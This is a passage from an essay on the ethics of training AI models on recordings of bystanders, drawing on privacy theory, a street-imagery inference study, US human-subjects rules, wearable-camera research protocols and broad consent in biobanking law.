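Training fits the theory less neatly. When Meta trains on a picture it already holds, the picture needn't reach anybody new, so all five values can stay the same. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, urged her to add the use of the information as an element, and that she is increasingly persuaded. She had company takeovers in mind, where a buyer gets data it could never have obtained directly, but training raises the same difficulty. Her theory offers little basis for judging training as such unless use is added. Applying the expanded theory would require knowing which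 uses of their images people in cafés and on streets accept, and surveys have hardly covered that so far.

Nissenbaum thinks that many new flows of information are beneficial, so she doesn't treat every broken norm as wrong. She starts with a presumption in favour of the existing norm, then compares it with the new practice on the interests of those affected, broader values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting. The purposes separate the two cases fairly well. People use streets to get somewhere safely, and a better pedestrian detector helps them do so. Training a general assistant on a picture taken in a café doesn't serve the purposes of the café. Telling a blind customer which seats are free does, but that justifies only taking the picture, not training on it.

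However, if enough people wear the glasses for long enough, training on what they see may become the norm, and the presumption would then favour Meta. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may call her trust in settled norms naive, because powerful people often set those norms. She hopes her method of comparison will expose such cases.

### From pedestrians to food trucks

Street footage looks most dangerous for what can be inferred from it later. Franchi, Sandhaus, Nissenbaum and colleagues tested this in *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery* (2025), using about 25 million dashcam images of New York City in which the provider had already blurred people. They searched for street vendors as an authority might. They used an off-the-shelf AI model to look for food trucks in 500,000 of the images, had human annotators check the ones it picked out, and trained a small detector on the result.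 Labelling took 4 hours, training took 44, and running the detector on the whole collection took 36.

Half of the food-truck violations that the city recorded in that period were within 127 feet of a confident detection. That figure measures only distance, so it doesn't show that a camera caught the truck that was fined. The researchers also searched for cyclists with boxes on their backs to map food delivery workers, and about 70% of a sample of the hits were correct. They didn't identify any individual. But around three quarters of the city's mobile food vendors have no permit and almost all street vendors are immigrants, so a map of where vendors stand could hurt them even if it doesn't show their faces.

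Franchi and colleagues consider it acceptable for researchers to share broad patterns of street vending from such footage with health authorities, and for planners to study how pedestrians move in order to time traffic lights. They think sending the same vending patterns to the police would be inappropriate, even if nothing else changed. They also want the affected groups to have some say in how others collect and use the information, which robotaxi companies don't usually offer pedestrians.

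Training a food-truck detector is technically much the same as training a pedestrian detector, and the difference lies in how people use them. So a pedestrian has little reason to mind that footage of her helped a car recognise pedestrians. She has more reason to mind that the company keeps an archive of footage for training, because anyone with access to it could later train a different detector.

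Nissenbaum argues that holding data legitimately does not entitle a company to whatever it can infer from that data, though companies often assume it does. Her best-known example is Target, which used purchase records to work out which customers were pregnant. The customers may have accepted that the shop knew what they bought, but the norms for information about pregnancy are stricter, and in her view they apply however the shop found out. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company that is allowed to film a woman in a wheelchair crossing the road still needs a separate justification for mapping where wheelchair users live. Using an assistant to guess a stranger's religion from her clothes also needs its own justification, even if every picture in the assistant's training data came from a public place.

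### Being used, and not being paid

Some wrongs don't depend on anything happening afterwards. In an essay for *The Point*, Pressly discusses a hacker who observes you without your knowledge. The hacker seems clearly to have acted wrongly, but it is much less clear how this has been bad for you. Pressly looks for an answer in what a self is, since who we are isn't completely up to us and we keep most of what we think to ourselves. Whatever the explanation, the intuition applies easily to the bedroom video but poorly to a street recording, where the developer isn't interested in any particular person and sees only what people showed to everyone else.

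Another explanation comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must not treat people merely as a means to our own ends. Applied to bystanders, this principle makes the robotaxi case seem worse than the menu case, which is the reverse of most people's intuitions. The robotaxi developer needs pedestrians in its footage, so it uses them as a means. The woman is in the picture of the menu by accident, and it is odd to say that someone has used her when her presence contributed nothing. She does become a means if the assistant is learning to find free seats.

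Using people as a means is also common and often harmless. A tourist who can't find the station follows the commuters, and a novelist on a bus listens to how people talk. Use probably becomes mistreatment when the user ignores what the other person would accept, or takes something that belongs to her. So the Kantian argument depends on whether the bystander would refuse. Most people probably would in the glasses case, but nobody knows whether they would in the robotaxi case.

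It may also seem unfair that the company makes money from her picture and she gets nothing. Meta tells people without an account that it "may still process information about you to develop and improve AI", in an AI policy quoted in *Who Really Controls Your Digital Likeness in the Age of AI Wearables?* (Riveros Gomez and Spector, 2026). Artists have a similar complaint. Goetze (2024) argues in *AI Art is Theft* that image generators involve an unethical theft of artists' labour. The public seems to sympathise. In the survey for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 90% of respondents from the public opposed training on copyrighted material without explicit consent, as did 64% of those who work with AI.

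This argument doesn't apply to bystanders, because they did no work. The woman was having lunch, and would have had it anyway. People often profit from others without owing them anything, as a café does when a theatre opens next door. Even if Meta did owe her a share, it would be tiny. If a model were worth a billion dollars and a billion pictures contributed equally to it, her share would be one dollar, and Meta would have to find out who she was to pay it. The lack of payment adds to the complaint of someone the company has already wronged, such as the wife, but it doesn't by itself show that training wrongs anyone.

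### Whether individual consent is the right tool

Several legal scholars think it is a mistake to consider only one bystander and one developer, as most of these arguments do. In *Privacy Dependencies*, Barocas and Levy (2020) describe how one person's privacy depends on what other people do and disclose, and trace this dependence to three sources.

One is social ties, where an observer learns about somebody through her friends or family. The online journal Jotwell's review of the article points out that genetic testing companies ask one customer for permission even though a genome also reveals things about relatives. Barocas and Levy use the term "bycatch" for information about one person that turns up while someone is collecting information about another. The term fits people in the background of a recording. It fits the wife and the flatmate best, because they were recorded on account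 of whom they live with. The woman in the café has no social tie to the wearer and was only sitting at a nearby table.

A bystander's privacy can also depend on recordings of other people, whether she resembles them or differs from them. If enough wheelchair users appear in street footage, a model can learn to recognise others who never appeared in it. A system that has learned how most people walk can flag someone who walks unusually. In both cases, the bystander's refusal wouldn't protect her, because developers could train the model on other people and then use it on her.

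The stranger's consent wouldn't protect other people who share her features. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) argues that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn about populations, then apply what they learn to anyone with the same features. In a shorter version for the LPE Project, *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, she imagines giving Google her data under "gold standard consent", even for a wage. Google would still use it to profile other women, millennials and cat lovers who hadn't agreed. Rights exercised individually can't represent these shared interests, so Viljoen wants more democratic institutions to decide how companies collect and use data.

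The legal scholars Joshua Fairfield and Christoph Engel reached a similar view in *Privacy as a Public Good* (2015) by comparing privacy to goods such as clean air. Each person who gives away data bears only part of the resulting harm, so even people who carefully protect their own interests will together give away too much. De Brouwer (2020) adds, in *Privacy self-management and the issue of privacy externalities*, that the users of a service get it partly in exchange for other people's data. The man in the café gets his menu translated, and in exchange Meta gets a picture that includes a woman who wanted neither. Helen Hester, a professor of gender and technology, says in *Welcome to the tech consent crisis* (Shanahan, 2026) that consent in such conditions "is being asked to do work it cannot do".

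Viljoen judges a use of data by whether it creates or worsens social inequality. A pedestrian detector that works equally well for everybody should pass this test, and a detector that helps the police fine unlicensed immigrants probably wouldn't. The test concerns later inference and use, and counts against training only when the training makes an unjust use possible. That is hard to judge in advance for a general assistant, which could help blind people find a seat and also help wearers assess strangers.

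Robotaxis also differ from recording glasses in practice, because a city council could decide for its pedestrians what robotaxi companies may keep, and residents could vote the council out. No obvious body represents everyone who might one day sit near someone wearing the glasses.

The collective view is incomplete, however. Suppose a perfectly democratic body allowed Meta to train on bedroom videos because the model would reduce inequality. The wife would still have a complaint about what the company did to her. Viljoen leaves room for this when she writes that damage to the individual is "not (only)" what makes such data collection wrong. Individual claims seem indispensable for recording and human viewing, which intrude on a particular person, but much less useful for inference, which can affect people who were never in the data.

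### Would every bystander have a veto?

If bystanders have a claim against training, any one of them could apparently block it by refusing. If an image shows thirty people crossing at a junction, each with an independent one-in-twenty chance of refusing, a robotaxi developer could use only about one such image in five. The lost images would mostly be of crowded scenes, which are the hardest for a car to handle. The same principle would stop tourists from photographing a square and news crews from filming a protest. Almost nobody thinks these activities need everyone's permission, and most do no harm.

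The objection succeeds against an absolute right, but few rights are absolute. O'Neil accepts that researchers may sometimes infringe a weak right if asking for consent would hold up important scientific progress. He distinguishes two reasons for not asking. The first is that asking would take so much time and money that the research would no longer be worth doing. This is compatible with respecting what people want, because it doesn't assume anyone would refuse. The second is that too many people would refuse. O'Neil considers this reason highly questionable, since the researcher would be avoiding the question precisely because people object.

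A robotaxi developer can honestly say that it doesn't ask pedestrians for consent because stopping every one of them would be absurd. Their claim against training is also weak, and there is no good evidence that most would refuse. This reasoning applies to making the recording, labelling it and training the detector, but not to searching the archive for food vendors, who would have an excellent reason to refuse.

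The glasses developer can also say that asking everyone in the café is impractical, but the surveys suggest that most of them would refuse, and the developer knows this. The developer also has less need to override them, because it could pay other people to make recordings for training. The woman may have only a slight claim against the training itself, since a small change in a model's parameters affects her so little. She has a stronger claim against a company that keeps her picture and shows it to strangers, which is how the picture gets into the training set.

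## Would research ethics treat a bystander as a research subject?

If a university research team had taken the picture in the café, an ethics committee might have had to decide whether the woman at the next table was a "human subject". In the United States, the Common Rule, which governs federally supported research on people, entitles subjects to informed consent unless a committee waives it. It gives much less protection to other people who appear in the data.

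### A face in the background

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them. A person is also a subject if the researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about them. Nobody at Meta interacts with the woman, so she could be a subject only if the picture contains identifiable private information about her.

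*Private Information*, a page from Texas Woman's University, defines both "private" and "identifiable". Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a context where a person can reasonably expect that "no observation or recording is taking place", or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it won't become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows who the person is or could readily find out. A bystander would count as a subject only if the information were both private and identifiable. The table applies these tests to three bystanders.

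| Bystander | Is the information about her? | Is it private? | Could the developer readily identify her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in robotaxi footage | Yes, in a thin sense, because the detector learns from her shape and movements | No | Perhaps, from her face |
| Woman in the café | Not until somebody describes her | Probably not | Perhaps, from her face |
| Wife in the bedroom | Yes, once a labeller describes the scene | Yes | Probably, through her husband's account |

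The words "about whom" exclude people who are merely nearby. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), a summary of a workshop held by the US Office for Human Research Protections, gives the example of scientists who fit air monitors to tractors to study the air, where the driver just happens to be present. The woman behind the menu is in much the same position, except that an air monitor doesn't record the driver's face, and a labeller who writes "woman eating alone" has produced information about her. Whether the picture is about her therefore depends partly on what the company tells its labellers to describe.

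The test for private information works poorly in a café. A diner knows that other people can see her, but she doesn't expect a stranger's glasses to record her. Read literally, the definition covers behavior only if the person can reasonably expect that no one is observing or recording it, so what she does in the café isn't private. A committee that read the definition more generously might disagree, but that would become harder to justify as smart glasses become more common, because expecting not to be recorded would become less reasonable.

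Identifiability depends on who has the picture. *Protection of Third Party Information in Research* (2001), by a National Institutes of Health committee, lists identifiable photographs among the things that can reveal a person's identity. It also distinguishes people an investigator could readily identify from those who would take time and special effort to trace. The document was advice to regulators, not policy. In 2001, putting a name to a stranger's face usually took a lot of effort. A company with facial recognition and a large collection of named photos could now do it in seconds, while a small robotics firm with the same picture might have no idea who the person was.

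The wife may be identifiable even with her face blurred, because Meta knows whose glasses recorded her. Experts disagreed about whether a link to a known person makes someone identifiable. The American Society of Human Genetics' *ASHG Family Medical History and Privacy Advisory Statement* (2000) warned that a man could be identifiable as the father of an enrolled participant, even without his name or address. NIH thought a family relationship alone usually wouldn't make somebody readily identifiable.

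Because the current definition includes the word "generates", what developers do with footage later can affect whether someone in it is a research subject. The definition NIH quoted in 2001 mentioned only obtaining identifiable private information. Under the current wording, a researcher who used street footage to work out that a particular woman was pregnant could make her a subject, even though filming her crossing the road had not.

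### The father who objected to a questionnaire

A dispute at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) forced regulators to consider whether one person's participation in a study could make somebody else a subject. In the summer of 1998, a man opened a questionnaire the university had sent to his daughter, who was in a long-running study of twins. It asked about her parents as well as her twin, and according to OHRP, the questions included the parents' physical characteristics and mental health. He complained that the rest of the family was in effect taking part in research without their consent, according to *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003).

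The federal Office for Protection from Research Risks, OHRP's predecessor, agreed that the study had violated his privacy, according to the American Society of Human Genetics. The office ruled that the university's ethics committee should have considered the risk to relatives. On 11 January 2000, it suspended the university's research on human subjects. VCU (2000) attributed the suspension to administrative deficiencies in its ethics committee rather than to improper care of participants. Amber's *Case at VCU Brings Ethics To Forefront* also reported that regulators had cited administrative reasons.

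The regulators lifted the suspension on 31 January, but an outside committee had to review each study again before that study could enrol new people. More than a thousand studies were affected. The regulators' complaint was that the original committee hadn't considered the relatives at all, and their decision didn't establish that every relative mentioned in a study is a subject. The geneticists' society noted in March 2000 that no overarching rule required relatives' consent, and that ethics committees had to decide case by case.

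Many researchers were alarmed anyway. Some stopped collecting information about third parties until the question was settled, according to VCU's *National forum will debate 'third party' research data* (2001). The forum's organiser pointed out that researchers had needed family histories to show that having relatives with breast cancer is a major risk factor. The geneticists' society argued that getting consent from every relative would make large family studies too cumbersome to carry out. It added that a family's medical history isn't strictly private, since relatives have shared it with each other, and that it is hearsay until somebody checks it against medical records.

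In January 2002, a federal advisory committee known as NHRPAC largely took the researchers' side. The National Human Research Protections Advisory Committee's *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* (2002) advised that recording information about a third party doesn't in itself make that person a subject. The decision belongs to the ethics committee, which should consider at least four things:

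- how much information the researchers collect about the third party
- how sensitive it is, and whether it could harm them
- whether researchers can record it in a way that protects their identity
- whether treating them as a subject would affect the rights or welfare of the original participant.

These factors, applied to recordings, would give the wife a much stronger claim than the woman in the café, who appears once, eating lunch. The last factor could work against the wife, though. To ask for her consent, the company would have to tell her what her husband's glasses had recorded, which he might consider an invasion of his own privacy.

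But NHRPAC limited its advice to information that a participant provides about somebody else, and a recording gives the bystander a stronger case for being treated as a subject. A daughter's answer about her father's mental health is her own belief and may be wrong. A video of the wife changing her clothes isn't hearsay, and she never shared it with anyone. The geneticists' main reasons for not treating the father as a subject therefore don't apply to the wife.

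Marianne Elliott, a research administrator who had worked for the federal regulator, thought the father was angry mainly because he hadn't been asked. She suggested in the 2003 article that ethics committees consider whether a reasonable person would want to be asked. Judging by the surveys of attitudes to smart glasses, the woman in the café would want to be asked.

### Protection without being a subject

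Ethics committees can also protect people who don't meet the definition of a research subject. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a later federal advisory committee, discusses people recorded by wearable sensors in public places and accepts that they might object if they knew. It recommends reducing the risk when a recording could expose them to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.

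SACHRP wanted to keep this duty narrow, partly because researchers already complain that ethics committees overreach. It told committees to review risks to non-subjects only when these exceed the ordinary risks of daily life, and to disregard harms that depend on a long chain of later events. Under the Common Rule, committees likewise should not consider the long-range effects of applying what a study finds. These limits make sense for a psychology experiment but work badly for an archive of street footage, because the worst thing that could happen to a food vendor in it is that somebody later trains a detector to find vendors. A committee might well check how the developer stores and labels the footage without ever discussing this danger.

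At the OHRP workshop, the bioethicist Seema Shah said she saw no good moral distinction between third parties and research participants who haven't consented. If people don't know about a risk, they can't take precautions, whatever the regulations call them. Her example was a third party catching Zika virus from a volunteer whom researchers had deliberately infected. That is far worse than appearing in a picture of a menu, but the argument doesn't depend on how serious the harm is. It also applies to the wife, who couldn't turn away from a camera she didn't know was recording.

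### Public behaviour and private companies

Even when people in public do count as subjects, researchers may not need their consent. The Common Rule, at 45 CFR 46.104(d)(2), exempts research that only observes public behaviour, including by video or sound recording, if it meets any one of three conditions. The first is that researchers record the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects. The second is that disclosing it outside the research wouldn't reasonably expose them to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. The third is that an ethics committee carries out a limited review of how the researchers protect privacy and confidentiality. Research on children can't use the third condition, and a robotaxi can hardly avoid filming children.

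The exemption lets a researcher count how many people cross on a red light without getting signed consent from each of them. Robotaxi footage with properly blurred faces would fit it well. Unblurred footage would also fit if disclosing it could do no such damage to the people shown. Disclosure wouldn't do such damage to most people crossing a road, but it could lead the city to fine an unlicensed vendor. Changing clothes in a bedroom plainly isn't "public behavior", but the regulation doesn't define the term, so a committee would have to decide whether eating lunch in a café qualifies.

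Most AI developers never have to consider this question. According to the Social Security Administration's copy of the definitions, the Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it normally doesn't cover a company that pays for its own training. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a company can argue that it is only improving a product. If a university lab with a federal grant and a robotaxi company trained the same detector on recordings of the same street, only the university would have to ask whether the pedestrians were subjects.

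That depends on who pays, which makes no difference to the pedestrians. A company could still follow the same standards voluntarily. They already exist, because health researchers and psychologists have been putting cameras and microphones on volunteers for years.

### Wearable cameras

Many studies with wearable cameras follow an ethical framework that Kelly and colleagues published in 2013. As *Developing a Protocol Using Wearable Cameras for Memory Training with Older Adults* summarises it, researchers should not share images or identify anyone in them without consent. Participants tend to forget they are wearing a camera, so they should be able to review the images and delete any they don't want researchers to have. Participants should also know what to do when somebody asks about the camera.

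*Physical activity and sedentary behaviour of female adolescents in Indonesia* applied the framework to girls who wore a camera on a chest harness. The camera took a photo roughly every ten seconds. The girls had to remove it in places such as toilets and changing rooms, and they carried a card with the research team's contact details. Anyone nearby could ask a girl to switch the camera off, and could contact the researcher to have images of themselves deleted.

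In an Oxford pilot, *Developing a Method to Test the Validity of 24 Hour Time Use*, the team set up the cameras so that a stranger who found a lost one couldn't open the images. Participants could first delete any images they chose, and then only the research team had access to the rest. Staff received extra ethical training in handling, storing and transferring images.

A more recent Oxford protocol, *Generation of a Free-Living Ground-Truth Validation Dataset for Wearable Measures*, doesn't require written consent from bystanders. But participants must explain the camera to family members, the people they live with, workplace managers and anyone else in a setting where people reasonably expect privacy, and get their verbal permission. For the general public, participants carry a script and an information card in case somebody asks.

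Under these rules, the husband would have needed his wife's permission before wearing a camera at home. That would have been a real improvement, although her permission to wear it at breakfast wouldn't cover leaving it on the bedside table while she changes. The woman in the café would probably have got an explanation only if she had noticed the camera and asked.

### Thirty seconds of sound

The Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR) is a device, now usually an app on an iPod, that records short samples of sound throughout a volunteer's day. *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* (Manson and Robbins, 2017) describes a study of 96 students in California. The app recorded for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes over three days, except between midnight and six in the morning. The students knew the pattern but couldn't tell when the app was recording.

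California law requires everyone in a private conversation to consent to its recording, so the students wore a badge 5.5 centimetres across with the words "This conversation may be recorded". On legal advice, the researchers treated anyone who kept talking as having passively consented. That is reasonable for a friend who has read the badge, but not for someone at the next table whose voice the microphone also picks up.

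The badge didn't spoil the study. Students who wore it found the recorder less obtrusive, and reported wearing the recorder more consistently, than students in an earlier study without a badge. They talked about the study more, but in less than 2% of their sampled conversations. This might encourage manufacturers who worry that a visible warning would ruin their product. However, the students were volunteers who received a $50 gift card and wore the badge for three days. Customers who have paid for stylish glasses may be less willing to put up with a visible warning.

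Before any researcher listened, the students could play their clips in private and delete as many as they liked. Across EAR studies, participants delete well under 1% of clips. This may be because the clips contain little to worry about, but few students are likely to listen to all of them, since three days of recording at this rate produces about 260 clips, or more than two hours of sound. The researchers suggested using a diary of the three days to find the parts that might matter. The people the students had talked to weren't at the review. Research assistants then transcribed what the participants said and classified the clips.

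Some researchers warn bystanders even where the law doesn't require it. In Utah, one person's consent is enough to record a conversation, but *Benchmarking Mental Health Status Using Passive Sensor Data*, a study that records participants continuously while they are awake, concludes that the people around them must know about the recording and have a chance to avoid it. Its participants also wear a badge.

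### A child's whole day

Researchers who study how children learn to talk often put a small recorder in a child's clothing and leave it on all day. It picks up parents, siblings and visitors, most of whom have never spoken to the researchers.

Researchers can limit the recording of visitors by scheduling around visits. In *The Effect of LENA (Language ENvironment Analysis) for Children with Hearing Loss*, a Danish study of three children, the researchers asked families to avoid days with longer social visits. Even people in the household may learn about the recording second-hand. In interviews for *Evaluating Users' Experiences of a Child Multimodal Wearable Device*, parents said that usually only one of them, mostly the mother, had attended the briefing on the home recordings and then told the other about it.

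*Longform recordings of everyday life* (Cychosz, Romeo and colleagues, 2020) describes the choices researchers have once they have a recording. Software can estimate how many words adults spoke and how often the child made a sound in a recording of up to 16 hours. The researchers can then delete the recording without sharing it. But then nobody can check whether the software counted correctly, or use the recording to answer a new question.

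If the researchers keep the audio, they can share it with other teams they vet individually, put it in a repository open to verified researchers, or make it public. Each option lets more people hear speakers who may not know they were recorded. Removing names may not protect the speakers' identities, since ethics committees disagree about whether a voice can be anonymized. Researchers may also have a legal duty to report some of what they hear, which limits confidentiality.

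### What a company could copy

The technical rules are the easiest to copy, and some would work better at a large company than at a university. Meta can encrypt recordings, restrict who opens them and log every access more reliably than a psychology department can. It could stop collecting training data at night, or whenever software recognises a bedroom or bathroom. It could also keep only the wearer's speech for training, just as the EAR assistants transcribed only the participants' speech. The software would need a sample of only the wearer's voice, so this would avoid the problem with registries of people who want to be left out.

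Letting wearers review pictures before anyone else sees them is also technically simple. Meta could show the man his picture of the menu that evening and keep it from labellers until he approved it. But his review would protect bystanders only if he thought about them, and the EAR figures suggest that he would delete very little. Researchers also sit participants down with headphones and explain why the review matters, whereas customers would get a notification and most would probably tap "approve all".

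Deleting recordings at a bystander's request depends much more on the sample being small. When somebody contacts the Indonesian team, a researcher can find out which girl was wearing the camera and look through her photos by hand. Meta would first have to work out which of millions of pairs of glasses took the picture, and the woman doesn't know the man's name. A robotaxi company could find the footage more easily, because it knows where each of its cars was at every moment. A pedestrian who gave a junction and a time could have that footage deleted without proving who she was, if she asked before the company used it for training.

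Verbal permission at home and at work depends on trust between researchers and participants. The team briefs each person, and the Oxford protocol adds a signed privacy agreement. Meta could require the same permission in its terms of service, but it couldn't tell whether anyone complied. The method would work much better when a robotics company pays people to film housework, because the company already knows who they are, can brief them, and could refuse to pay for a recording until the flatmate has agreed. The company has no obvious excuse for not doing this, since it would cost little.

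The rule that only the research team may look is the hardest to transfer. In the California study, the team included 11 research assistants who classified the clips. At Meta, the people looking have included contractors at an outsourcing company in another country. Training can teach contractors to handle images properly, but it can't make the group small. A company could still give every labeller a button that removes a picture from the training set, without penalizing anyone for pressing it. That would have given the worker who saw the wife an option besides telling a journalist.

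## Can broad consent cover people who signed nothing?

Researchers who put a camera on a volunteer can usually explain what the recordings are for, but a company that keeps recordings for years often can't, because it hasn't decided which models to train on them. Medical researchers had the same difficulty with biobanks, which store biological samples and data from donors. Their usual solution is broad consent, in which the donor agrees once to research that nobody has planned yet, within stated limits and under continuing oversight.

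### Why biobanks stopped asking every time

Ordinary research consent covers one study, so researchers who wanted to use a stored sample for another had to find the donor, who might have moved or died, and ask again. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025) explain in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* that this became increasingly burdensome as biobanks grew. People also build biobanks partly to answer questions that haven't come up yet, and nobody can describe those questions to a donor when she gives blood.

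Broad consent still has limits. According to *Governing the research-care divide in clinical biobanking*, Dutch ethics committees generally don't accept blanket consent, which allows any use. They require consent to be confined to a particular area of research.

An example in the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft for public consultation, shows how broad consent can work. Several university hospitals share patients' treatment data for research. When a patient comes in, the hospital asks whether researchers may use her data in a range of named medical disciplines. If she agrees, it stores the data under a code instead of her name. An independent ethics committee must approve each project before researchers can use the data for it. The hospitals list every project on a website and send details to patients who subscribe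 to a newsletter. If they want to add a discipline, they ask her again. After five years they stop adding new treatment data unless she renews her consent, though researchers can use the older data for a further specified period.

The patient can withdraw at any time, but withdrawal does not undo past use. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei (WMA, 2016), a set of ethical principles for health databases and biobanks, limits withdrawal to future use of data that still identifies the person. Donors must be told beforehand that they lose this option once the biobank makes their data non-identifiable. Under the GDPR, as the EDPB interprets it, an organisation that receives a withdrawal must stop using the data. It must then delete or anonymise the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. Anything it did lawfully before the withdrawal remains lawful, so a finished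 study is unaffected. Similarly, deleting a recording does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

Rothstein and colleagues doubt that the right to withdraw protects many donors, because few will remember what they signed years or decades ago. The woman in the café never signed anything, and she would not receive the newsletters that a biobank can send its donors.

### What the donor has to be told

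The Common Rule has offered broad consent as a separate option since its 2018 revision. Broad consent covers only the storage, maintenance and "secondary" research use of identifiable information or samples, meaning research on material collected for another purpose. Training a model on a picture that a man took to translate a menu is a secondary use, though the Common Rule wouldn't normally apply to Meta.

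The Code of Federal Regulations (*45 CFR § 46.116*, 2019) lists what the person must be told. The table compares this list with a bare clause in a product's terms of service that lets the company use recordings for "improving our products".

| What broad consent must include | What the clause provides |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable risks, and expected benefits to the person or others | A hint of benefit in the word "improving", and no risks |
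| How far records that identify the person will stay confidential | Nothing |
| A statement that taking part is voluntary, and that refusing or stopping carries no penalty | Nothing; someone who rejects the terms usually can't use the product |
| The types of research, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow | "Products", which could mean a translation feature or an advertising system |
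| What information researchers might use, whether they might share it, and what kinds of institution might receive it | "Recordings" |
| How long storage and use may last, which can be indefinitely | Nothing |
| A warning that the person won't hear about particular studies and might have refused some of them, unless researchers will give her the details | Nothing |
| A warning that researchers may not tell her about clinically relevant results, unless they always will | Nothing |
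| Whom to contact with questions or after a harm | Nothing |

Researchers must also tell donors of biological samples, where relevant, whether anyone may profit from the samples or sequence their whole genome. An ethics committee can't drop or change any of these elements. The person must also have a chance to discuss the decision in language she understands.

A company could fill some of these gaps elsewhere in its policies. Meta, for example, names the kinds of recordings it uses and says how long it keeps voice recordings. Most of the remaining elements would be easy to add, but a consumer company seems unlikely to tell customers that they might have refused some of its projects had they known about them. The description of the research would also need to be more candid. *Understanding Broad Consent* (Maloy and Bass, 2020) advises researchers to mention possible studies that raise sensitive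 ethical, religious or cultural issues, such as work with embryonic stem cells. For street footage, the obvious equivalents are face recognition and use by the police.

European law has a similar idea but a shorter list. Recital 33 of the GDPR, an explanatory passage reproduced in VeraSafe's *Recital 33 Consent to certain areas of scientific research*, says researchers often can't fully identify their purposes when they collect data, so people should be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" in keeping with recognised ethical standards. They should also be able to choose only some areas, or parts of projects, as far as the purpose allows. The EDPB doesn't consider "scientific research" specific enough by itself, but would accept a field such as oncology or criminology.

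The UK has written this idea into its legislation. Section 68 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in the part headed *Data protection and privacy*, accepts consent to an area of scientific research on four conditions:

- the consent falls short of the usual definition only because it covers an area of research
- nobody can fully identify the purposes when asking for it
- asking in this way fits the recognised ethical standards of the field
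- the person can agree to only part of the research, as far as the intended purposes allow.

The section came into force on 5 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026).

An AI developer would first have to show that it is doing scientific research. A business can qualify, as the explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025) make clear. But the EDPB presumes that work is scientific only if it meets six criteria, which include following ethical standards, opening methods and results to criticism, and aiming to add to society's general knowledge. A robotaxi company that studied pedestrian detection with a university, went through ethical review and published the results might qualify. A company that trains its next assistant in secret would find it much harder to qualify. The EDPB also objects to making consent to research a condition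 of an unrelated service, so even the wearer's own consent might not be valid.

The Declaration of Taipei requires more than the American list in some respects. Donors must be told about the rules of access, how the biobank is governed and the procedures for incidental findings. An ethics committee must approve the biobank and the uses of what it holds. But the declaration is addressed mainly to physicians, and the WMA is revising it. According to the programme for a meeting in September 2026, speakers were to discuss protecting people through "informed consent and/or other safeguards" (WMA (2026)), so consent may become less central in the next version.

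### Is broad consent informed?

Critics of broad consent object that nobody can give informed consent to research that doesn't exist yet. Defenders reply that biobanks bring large benefits at little risk, that broad consent respects autonomy and fits existing practice, and that donors are protected by secure storage, ethical review and the right to withdraw. In *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, Hofmann (2009) argues that these defences are flawed, and that the conditions proposed for broad consent are either so strict that no research could meet them or leave important problems unaddressed.

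Even a defender of broad consent can reject the argument from low risk. Sheehan (2011), in *Broad consent is informed consent*, a letter to the BMJ, points out that some people care much more than others about controlling their personal information. Agreement about the size of the risks and benefits wouldn't settle how each person should weigh them. In the café example, a developer may be right that one picture hardly affects anyone and still not know what the woman would choose.

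A better defence is that people can make an informed decision to leave the details to somebody else. A diner who orders whatever the chef is cooking knows roughly what it will cost and that the kitchen will respect her nut allergy, even though she doesn't know what the dish will be. Similarly, a donor can make an informed decision to let a committee choose among future cancer studies, as long as she knows who will choose and which kinds of study are ruled out.

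Some researchers prefer dynamic consent, which lets donors accept or refuse each new project after receiving information about it, usually online. Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg compared broad and dynamic consent in a 2013 paper, *Broad versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, and still preferred broad consent for long-running biobanks. They worried that dynamic consent might encourage the "therapeutic misconception", where participants mistake research for treatment intended to help them. It would also make individuals responsible for the ethical review of projects. The Ethics Blog (2013) commented that hundreds of thousands of people would have to keep up with research on their old samples for the rest of their lives. Asking them achieves little if they end up approving everything out of habit, a worry that *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* also raises. Steinsbekk and colleagues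 did want broad consent to adopt dynamic consent's better communication methods.

More recent doubts concern how long consent should last. Rothstein and colleagues imagine a healthy 25-year-old who gives a biobank a blood sample and unlimited access to her future health records. Years later those records may mention mental illness, domestic violence or an addiction, and she might no longer agree to share them. They propose that access to new records last for a limited period, such as five years, after which the biobank would have to ask again. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* describes research that supports them, which found that participants' initial preferences don't reliably predict their later views.

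Patients' support for broad consent may also be shallower than surveys suggest. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 members and 9 representatives of German patient organisations. Twelve of the 22 spoke in favour of broad consent, but they mostly liked the reuse of data for research. They disliked the lack of information, the missing research aim and the long duration, which are the features that make consent broad. The members came from organisations with their own patient registries, so they were probably unusually sympathetic.

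Broad consent can still be useful, but it works best when the area is narrow enough for people to predict what it includes. A paid volunteer could give good broad consent to research on pedestrian detection, because she could guess that it includes detecting people in the rain and excludes looking for unlicensed food vendors. "Training a general assistant" has no such boundary. The assistant may translate menus this year and judge a stranger's mood next year, and both would be improvements to the product. Even a wearer who reads all the terms is therefore giving something close to blanket consent.

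### Can the wearer agree for everyone else?

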